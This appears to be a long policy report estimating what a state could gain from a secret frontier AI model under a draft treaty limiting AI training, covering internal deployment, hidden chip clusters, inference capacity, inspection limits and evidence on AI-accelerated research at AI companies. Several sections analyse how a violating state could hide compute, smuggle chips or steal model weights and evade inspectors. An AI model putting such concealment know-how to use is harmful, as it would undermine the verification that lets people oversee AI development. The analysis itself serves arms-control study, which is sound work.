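# What a State Could Gain from a Secret AI Model It Never Releases

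## What a hidden model is and how its value can be judged

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program that gets its abilities from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest general capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models and sell access to them. A government could secretly train one or take one over. A *hidden model* is a frontier model that only its holder uses, and the holder conceals its existence or true capability.

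Whether a hidden model breaks an international agreement on AI depends on what the agreement restricts. A *training limit* forbids or caps the creation of models, usually by the amount of computation that goes into them. A *release ban* forbids giving outsiders access to a model but lets its holder train it and use it at home. A state that signed a training limit and then secretly trained a frontier model would be a *violating state*. Under a release ban alone, the same state would break no rule as long as it kept the model to itself. How much that loophole matters depends on how much of a model's value its owner can get without sharing it. Nobody has documented a violation of this kind, so the evidence has to come from cases that partly resemble one.

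### Training, internal use and release

*Training* creates a model. A company runs thousands of chips in a data centre, often for months, until the program can write, code and reason. *Internal use* begins when the holder puts the model to work, for example when an engineer fixes a bug in the company's software with an assistant that no customer has seen. In a *limited release*, the holder gives access to a few chosen outsiders, such as a bank's security team that gets a login under contract. *Public deployment*, or release, opens the model to outsiders generally, as a product, a paid service or a download of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A student who opens a chatbot on a phone is using a publicly deployed model.

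Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, count only systems that the developing organisation alone can use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites a broader definition that also allows access by a few outside experts, and notes that some models may stay internal for their whole lifetime. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining a company's core systems, even if the public can buy access to the same model. An internally deployed model is therefore not necessarily unreleased, and an unreleased model may not be hidden. A company that announces a model and then withholds it has concealed nothing, unless it understates what the model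 can do.

A state's intelligence services, armed forces and weapons laboratories could all use one model without any outsider having access to it. A company that lent a model to the same agencies would be making a limited release, because those agencies are outside the company.

The same model can also be worth more to an insider than to a customer. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how companies internally run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and how internal systems can get permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. It also points out that internal use generates none of the outside evidence that released models steadily produce, such as user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors.

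### The gap that already exists

Companies have been holding back capable models since at least 2022. According to Stix and colleagues, an Anthropic employee said that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) used that model as its opening example of a growing pattern and said it would not be released for months. The article also mentions "Gemini for Google", a coding assistant trained on Google's proprietary data and used only by the company's own engineers.

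By November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether to keep releasing frontier models at all. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some employees favour reserving future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

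Mills's sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But in one public result, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. This is strong evidence of what an unreleased model can do, but weaker evidence of how far it is ahead of public models. Establishing that would require having a public model attempt the same problem.

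Safety drives the debate that Mills describes, but there are also self-interested reasons to keep a model internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether AI companies would release models able to do AI research. Half of them expected the companies to keep these models internal, a fifth expected release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. In 12 interviews, the researchers said that a release would speed up competitors. In ten, they mentioned scarce computing power, since a chip that is serving a customer cannot also run an experiment. One participant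 guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of AI researchers' salaries.

Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and the team sought out some of them for their published work on self-improving AI, so the counts are better evidence of which arguments people make than of how common each opinion is. The main argument for release was financial. One participant, a startup founder, said that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. A state funds its secret programmes from taxes, so this commercial pressure would hardly affect it.

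### Decisive advantage and useful edge

Much of the worry about a secret AI programme rests on the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition, which requires advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds the condition that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely.

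Nuclear weapons make a decisive advantage very hard to achieve. Patell and Guest observe that the holder would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to below disastrous levels, and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) also holds that any decisive military advantage requires defeating nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". Subnuclear dominance would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. A strategic monopoly would overturn the nuclear balance as well. Only the monopoly is decisive in the full sense, though the difference might matter little to a state hit by the cyberweapon.

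In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, the analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued that nuclear deterrence restrains even states with far better technology. An attacker cannot rehearse a first strike or a malware campaign on the real target. According to the summary published under the name of the host, Rodriguez, even a strike that is 95% effective leaves the stakes unchanged. Such a strike against a rival with 300 warheads would leave 15 of them.

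AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that deterrence may not hold. By the mid-2030s, it argues, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, so that the leading state could build enough to make a disarming strike realistic. A hidden model could supply the designs, but its owner would still have to build the hardware on a huge scale, where satellites can see it.

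Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether the lead would be large enough. Suppose AI advances through numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over a rival at level 29. To get far ahead and stay there, the leader must prevent rivals from stealing its model, sabotaging its data centres and *distilling* the model, which means training their own on its answers. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, similarly says that early economic leads may erode as rivals imitate and invest, or may reinforce themselves.

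A hidden lead might last longer than a public one of the same size, because rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query and have no reason to bomb a data centre they believe is harmless. Their spies could still steal the model if they found out what the data centre held. Secrecy also does not make the lead larger to begin with. In most plausible cases, the advantage to estimate is a useful edge, such as better intelligence, faster research or a weapon that works once. Such an edge can do serious harm even if it does not give anyone control of the world.

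### Three positions on where the value lies

Some researchers think the main advantages of AI come from internal use, which a ban on release would not prevent. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because the systems a company uses now shape what it can build later. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, a gain that would make the revenue from selling access look small. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the strongest form of this view, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that AI that improves AI turns even a small lead into one that nobody can close. The paper quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive. Kwon and Casper, like Stix and colleagues, write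 about the oversight of companies, so applying their arguments to a treaty is an inference. It is a fairly small one, since Stix and colleagues expect many of their concerns to remain if companies merge with government projects.

Others think that a model does little until many people use it, so a state that kept one secret would forgo most of its value. The main argument for this view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it, individual users adopting those products, and the products spreading through society. It finds that this spread is slow wherever safety is critical. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the thesis that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop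 it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a compatible conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) says that a state with AGI would still need to turn it into wealth and power, and would sometimes fail to do so.

An intelligence agency that runs a model on intercepted messages has deployed it, even though no citizen will ever see it. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is therefore an argument against hidden models mainly where the benefit needs many users, as economic growth does, and much less so where a few hundred specialists can do the work.

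The third position is that the answer differs by field. Its best support comes from a literature older than today's models. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, Green and Long (2017) looked at military capabilities that may stop working once an adversary learns of them. A government that conceals such a capability can still use it in war but cannot deter an adversary who does not know it exists. Green and Long propose asking whether the capability is unique and how easily the adversary could counter it. A state should conceal a unique capability that is easy to counter, but it can reveal one for political gain if it could replace the capability and the adversary would be slow to counter it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long found the same pattern in long peacetime rivalries.

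The third position, that the answer depends on the field, is the best starting point, because one of the others generalises from AI research and the other from the civilian economy. But it remains weak until someone says which fields matter and why.

### Five questions for every case

The same five questions can be put to a company's unreleased model, a wartime codebreaking office or an illegal weapons laboratory.

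1. **What could the holder do that others could not?** The comparison is with the best that rivals had at the time. A model that impresses everyone but merely matches a public one gives its holder no edge.

2. **What computing and staff did it need?** Training takes one large block of computation, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. *Inference*, running the trained model to get answers or actions from it, takes more for every copy at work. Chips and electricity are things an inspector can look for, and every extra employee is a possible leak.

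3. **How much could be used without being seen?** Some uses leave no trace outside the building. Others produce an attack, a factory or a suspiciously well-informed decision.

4. **How long did the edge last?** In the 1960s the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success and kept quiet about it. Then a spy ring told Moscow, and by Green and Long's account it took years to recover even part of the ability.

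5. **What would public release have added?** Release can bring revenue, outside users who find faults, and a reputation that deters. It also hands rivals the tool. If a violating state would have gained little by releasing its model, a release ban costs it little.

Most of the modern evidence comes from companies and allied government agencies, which are imperfect stand-ins for a violating state. A company buys its chips openly, recruits in public and usually means to sell its model eventually. Its staff also talk, and the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected leaks and boasting to reveal capabilities. A violating state would have to hide its purchases, power supply and people from inspectors and foreign spies, probably with fewer chips. An agency that gets a model by agreement with its maker is in an even easier position than a company, because the maker has already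 done the training and the agency has no treaty inspector to deceive.

But a company has no army and no foreign codes to break, and it answers to laws, some of which now cover internal use. A state could give a model secret intelligence, weapons data and orders that no company would accept. Companies and states are not fully separate, however. Patell and Guest note that the US government has given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards with a ceiling of $200 million for military uses of AI, and that Chinese military researchers have long treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Still, anyone relying on evidence from companies will tend to overestimate the computing power a violator could use and underestimate what it would be willing to do with the resulting model.

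## A secret project under a draft treaty: what a hidden cluster could train and run

No treaty limits the training of AI models today, so any estimate of what a violating state could do has to start from a proposed one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, contains a complete draft. The treaty is meant to postpone AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task, perhaps for decades. The United States and China would lead it, and other states would join later. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign. But their draft puts a number on each limit, which many proposals don't, so we can calculate what a state that cheated could achieve.

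### What the draft forbids and what it allows

The draft prohibits any training run above 1e24 FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). A run between 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have prohibited a model that was near the state of the art in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) counts about 30 models above 1e25 FLOP as of 2025. Other proposals are more lenient. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit, ranging from MIRI's 1e24 to 1e27 FLOP.

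MIRI's limit is so low because training methods keep improving. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 1e26 FLOP now would take 1e24 in a little over four years, and the limit would no longer prevent it. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient ways to train general-purpose models, ways to spread training across distant sites, and better AI chips, but it exempts applications such as medical diagnosis. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors inside organisations whose work is close to the restricted research.

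Inspectors would check compliance with the training limit by tracking chips, which the draft measures in *H100-equivalents*, after Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that many. States have 120 days to register their clusters and must update the register every 90 days.

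The draft is much more lenient toward models that already exist. It lets people keep using them, partly because the weights of many are already public and nobody could enforce a ban. It caps further training of an old model at 1e23 FLOP. The register lists chips, and none of the fifteen articles requires a state to list the models it trained earlier. A government could therefore keep an unreleased model from before the agreement and run it in a declared facility, for intelligence analysis or cyber operations, without breaking the training limit. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less access to sensitive military and intelligence sites. The government would be in breach only if it used the model for restricted AI research or ran it on an undeclared cluster.

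Scher and colleagues focus on training because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI much just by running. They warn that a more dangerous model would require controls on inference too, which they consider harder to verify. Their reason for focusing on training has quickly weakened. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time such an agreement took effect.

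### Training, keeping or stealing a model

A state could get a hidden model by training one in secret, keeping one from before the agreement, or stealing one.

Training a model in secret takes the most resources. The state needs a large stock of chips outside the register, a power supply, training data and a team that knows how to build a frontier model. The team need not be huge. Scher and colleagues note that the paper on DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors and OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors. David Luan, the head of an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a frontier model with a giant amount of computing power. A state without such people would have to recruit them from companies, where colleagues would notice their absence.

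*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power for AI. Evading export controls is easier than evading inspectors with a right to enter Chinese data centres, but the figures suggest that sales records alone would miss many chips.

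A model is a set of files, so keeping an old one requires almost nothing except the chips to run it. The government would have to own a frontier model or obtain one from a company, whose staff would know it existed. A model normally loses value as newer ones overtake it, but a training limit would slow that loss. If the other parties obeyed the agreement, nobody would train a better model, and whoever was ahead at the start could stay ahead for years. A state that expected the agreement would have a reason to finish its largest training run first, because the draft treats any model made before it takes effect as an existing one.

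A state could steal a model through an intelligence operation instead of paying to train one. It would need a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn that American and Chinese companies lease space in the same data centres, where an attacker could plant a spying device or tamper with hardware. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario for a negotiated slowdown of AI, assumes that governments eventually become confident they can prevent such thefts. The project lists as an open question whether anyone will be able to tell early on. A stolen model puts the thief level with the victim and ahead of everyone else. To get ahead of the victim, the thief would have to improve the model or use it in ways the victim avoids.

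### How long a secret training run would take

The length of a training run is the total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by the useful FLOP each chip performs per second. An H100 can in theory perform 9.9e14 FLOP a second in the 16-bit number format common in AI, but real runs lose much of that to waiting and communication. If each chip delivers 4e14 FLOP a second, about 40% of the maximum, a thousand chips working on a single run without breakdowns perform 4e17 FLOP a second. They reach the draft's limit of 1e24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

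| Chips | 1e24 FLOP (the draft's limit) | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 FLOP | 1e27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 1,000 chips would take 11.7 days to reach 1e24. They assume 50% efficiency and a less precise 8-bit format, which roughly doubles each chip's speed. These assumptions shorten every time in the table by a factor of about 2.5. Even then, the 16 chips a state may leave unregistered would need two years to reach the limit.

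The draft treaty's limit is far below the computation used to train leading models. The first model above 1e26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. It took over a hundred times as much computation as the draft allows. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027. Companies publish few figures for their training runs, so this report assumes a round 1e27 FLOP for a leading model of late 2026. A run of that size would occupy 100,000 chips for 289 days. A thousand chips could exceed the treaty's limit within a month, but they would need about 79 years to match such a model with the same methods.

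Better methods would narrow the gap. If a violating state kept finding improvements at the historical rate while everyone else obeyed the research restrictions, after three years it would need one twenty-seventh of the computation for the same result. The 1e27 FLOP run would shrink to about 4e25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could finish in roughly four months. Finding those improvements also takes chips, though Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefit of several of the most valuable ones depends on the scale of training. A small hidden laboratory could therefore find promising methods without knowing which would work in a frontier model.

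It is uncertain how much having less computing for experiments would slow a project. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If that is right, a small project would lose most of its speed, though somewhat less than its share of the chips would suggest.

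An open national programme would be far larger. Epoch AI calculated that the United States could in principle gather about 27 million H100-equivalents for one and reach around 3e29 FLOP in 100 days, 300 times the assumed frontier run. A secret programme would quickly fall behind a rival that had abandoned the agreement and was racing openly. Its prospects would be much better against rivals that complied with the agreement.

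### How many copies a small cluster could run

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) for each of its *active parameters*, the weights it uses for that token. In many models, these are only a fraction of all the weights. A model with an assumed 200 billion active parameters needs about 4e11 FLOP per token.

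Chips are usually less efficient at running a model than at training one, because they spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. If each chip delivers 1e14 useful FLOP a second, it produces 250 tokens a second, and 1,000 chips produce 250,000. An *agent* is a copy of the model that works through a task on its own, such as searching a program for flaws. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, faster than anyone can type, the cluster can run 5,000 of them continuously.

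Both the size of the model and the efficiency of the chips could be quite different. These are the numbers of agents that 1,000 chips could run, still at 50 tokens a second each:

| Active parameters | 3e13 useful FLOP/s per chip | 1e14 useful FLOP/s per chip | 3e14 useful FLOP/s per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 6,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 200 billion | 1,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 trillion | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

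The calculation leaves out the computing that agents use to read, so the true numbers could be well below those in the table for agents that read long documents or a large body of code. Under the middle assumptions, even the 16 chips that the draft leaves unregistered could run about 80 agents, if the model fits in their memory.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, the same as the number of agents in the middle case. The cluster would not necessarily match those companies, because an agent may be much worse than a good researcher at choosing what to work on, and how much such agents speed up research has to be measured. Still, several thousand agents working without rest would be a lot of labor for an intelligence agency.

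A public service needs far more chips. Suppose that a billion people each use 10,000 tokens a day, including the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. They would need about 116 million tokens a second, which would occupy about 460,000 chips on the same assumptions, with no spare capacity for busy hours. The hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could serve only about two million such users. A state that does not offer its model to the public can do without nearly all of the chips that a public service would need for inference.

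The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that the shortage of advanced chips was especially acute for the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies, which had not set aside enough money in earlier years for facilities to house them. The agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks. A state violating the treaty could hardly solve a shortage like that by renting computing power, since every outside supplier would be one more party that knew the secret.

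The violating state could also run a useful intelligence operation on a cluster too small for a competitive AI laboratory. An agent that sifts intercepted messages needs little beyond the chips it runs on, whereas an agent that invents a new training method needs more chips to test it, and 5,000 such agents would have to queue for them.

### What inspectors could find

A cluster's size largely determines whether anyone would notice it. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts continuously and needs a conspicuous cooling plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such sites are still mostly detectable, mainly by satellite, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to detect because their buildings look more like ordinary commercial ones. Their 10-megawatt figure rests on a single open study, in which a program that classifies satellite images found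 every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

Scher and colleagues give similar figures and are slightly more confident. They consider clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find those of around 10,000. They call the outlook unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten differ mainly over deliberate concealment. They agree that hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but do not think inspectors could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) likewise expects that inspectors would struggle to find well-hidden data centres with strong security.

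Neither group, then, is confident of finding a cluster of 1,000 chips, which is enough to run thousands of copies of a kept or stolen model. A frontier training run on 100,000 chips would be much harder to hide. The draft is therefore better at stopping a state from secretly training a new frontier model than from secretly using one it already has.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend that inspectors track chips rather than start from buildings, because only a few companies can make the chips. That works well for new chips and less well for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted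 for. Those million chips are a rough ceiling on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though nobody has evidence that one owner holds them all.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, the plan's creators think investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips is about 300,000. If one state held all of them and each matched an H100, it could complete a run of 1e27 FLOP in a little over three months. In an online discussion of the plan, a reader quoted the project's estimate that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing before a deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That would be a share of a much larger future stock, of at least 100 million, and it leaves out the chance of discovery after the deal begins. The AI Futures Project also says that its own team members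 had different intuitions about covert projects, so these figures are very uncertain.

Another dispute is whether a hidden project must be in one place. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will learn to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If they are right, rules for large sites alone will not work, and inspectors must keep track of small ones too. Scher and Thiergart reach the same conclusion. This is why MIRI's draft restricts research into such methods and sets its threshold for registration as low as 16 chips, even though its drafters expect trouble enforcing it.

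Harack and colleagues also disagree with the drafters, Scher and colleagues, about timing. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after a few years of serious work. Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. Much of the difference comes from what each group is willing to demand. Under the draft, inspectors who cannot tell what a chip is doing can have it switched off. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would let armies and intelligence agencies keep using their chips for secret work. Aaron Scher of MIRI contributed to both studies, so the two groups are not fully independent.

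Informants may reveal a cluster that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international verification at every size of cluster, and their draft offers informants and their families asylum. Koopmanschap and Barten reply, in effect, that a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces. Whistleblowers are a greater risk to a secret training programme with 200 specialists, each a potential informant, than to a stolen model run on 1,000 chips, which might need only a small technical staff and a list of cleared users. Automation would reduce the number of potential informants further, because copies of the model could do some of the staff's work.

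The threat of punishment would also deter scientists on a state's secret programme less than it would deter civilian researchers. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but the government would protect scientists on its own programme. Scher suggests that national leaders publicly declare such work a serious offence even when a superior orders it, but a leader who had approved the programme could make the same declaration.

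The draft allows a *challenge inspection*, a visit at short notice, if a site comes under suspicion. The host must open the site within 24 hours, and a country can face up to 20 such visits a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, and its first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, though according to Scher no state has ever requested one. A veto would at least give the other side some information, and the draft lets both countries keep looking with their own spies and satellites.

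## Unreleased models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: how much they speed up AI research

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could run several thousand agents, but we can't infer from that number alone how much research they would get done. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose researchers can use new models before customers can.

### How a model helps to build its successor

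Stix and colleagues, writing in April 2025, called AI researchers the scarcest and most valuable labour in an AI company. A company that automates this labour can use each model to build the next one:

1. The company trains a model that can write code and run experiments, and its own researchers get it first.
2. The researchers give it work on the next model. Stix and colleagues cite three such jobs: writing the software that trains and runs AI, helping to design chips, and producing and selecting training data.
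3. The team tries the resulting ideas in small training runs and drops the ones that fail.
4. The surviving ideas go into a full-size training run, which produces a better model.
5. The researchers switch to the better model and start again with a stronger assistant.

The leading developer has the best AI assistant for its research and so can pull further ahead, which Stix and colleagues describe as a "winner takes all" dynamic. However, a slow or failed step can delay the rest of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks that work down into designing improvements, writing tests, building infrastructure, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merging what works into the main training run.

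None of the five steps involves the public. Researchers find out whether an idea worked by testing the new model, which requires chips and a good set of tests but no customers. Customers help indirectly, because their payments buy chips and their complaints expose faults that the company's tests missed. A state can replace the payments with taxes. The complaints would be harder to replace, but faults in tasks such as speechwriting hardly matter in a model used only to help train the next one.

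### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI published its measurements on 6 September 2026. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI also said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028.

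The 3.1 figure measures how long agents run. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it into 24.8 hours of agent work for each eight-hour human day, spread over many agents running at once, including agents launched by other agents. Six hours spent on a bad idea add as much to the total as six hours spent on a good one. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or maintain infrastructure.

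OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring research output, but they are ambiguous. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, which allows more experiments with or without agents. Agents succeeded more often at tasks of every length, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than one might infer from these figures.

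OpenAI's figures also don't measure how much its unreleased models add, because they cover nearly all the coding agents its researchers use without separating unreleased models from those on sale. A competitor could have bought some of the same help.

### Why faster coding does not mean equally fast research

Suppose that AI can accelerate a share *f* of research time by a factor *a*, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole then speeds up by

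1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*).

If half of the work goes ten times faster, *f* is 0.5 and *a* is 10. A job that took 100 days now takes 55 (50 for the unaccelerated half and 5 for the other), a speed-up of 1.82. Even if AI did its half instantly, the job would still take 50 days, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. Engineers call this Amdahl's law and first used it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. It already applies at Anthropic, where, according to The Decoder, human review of code has become the bottleneck.

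Anthropic's code figures should be read with this in mind. In June 2026, the company reported that Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). In October, the news site Infobae reported on a securities filing that put Claude's share at over 90% in September. According to the filing, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

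Thomas Kwa tried to turn an earlier figure, an eightfold rise in code, into an estimate of how much more productive the researchers had become. He did so in a July note for METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. The note allows for researchers changing how they work, for example by coding a quick test of an idea they would once have thought through first. Let β be the share of time that coding used to take, *g* the speed-up of an hour of coding, and σ a measure of how easily extra code can stand in for other work. The researcher's overall gain *U* and the growth in code *M* are then

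*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)) and *M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

When σ is zero, code cannot replace any other work, and the first equation becomes Amdahl's law. If coding used to take half of the time, code output could then at most double, so an eightfold rise means either that code can replace some other work or that much of the new code is of little use. Kwa observed that for an eightfold rise, *U* hardly depends on σ. With β at one half, *U* is 2.7 when σ is 0.5 and 2.9 when σ is 2. For a 45-fold rise, the same values of σ give 3.7 and 12, so it becomes harder to infer gains in research from the amount of code as AI writes more of it. Kwa also noted that others at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

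Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments still need chips. Anthropic said it saw a roughly fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public, and that doubling overall progress would take a gain about ten times larger, or around fortyfold. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that threshold in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It guesses that making researchers work five times faster would be enough, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eight times. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already bring progress close to double its old pace.

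It is hard to establish whether the gain was really fourfold, because people judge their own speed poorly. In a METR survey from May 2026, the median participant reported working three times faster with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered earlier findings that people overrate the help they get. A controlled experiment would settle the matter, but by February 2026 METR no longer trusted its own experiment. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who refuse probably gain the most from it.

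### An outside estimate of Anthropic's pace

Measuring the models themselves avoids most of these problems. If AI makes research faster, models should improve more each year than they did the year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) takes this approach. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

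METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has climbed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

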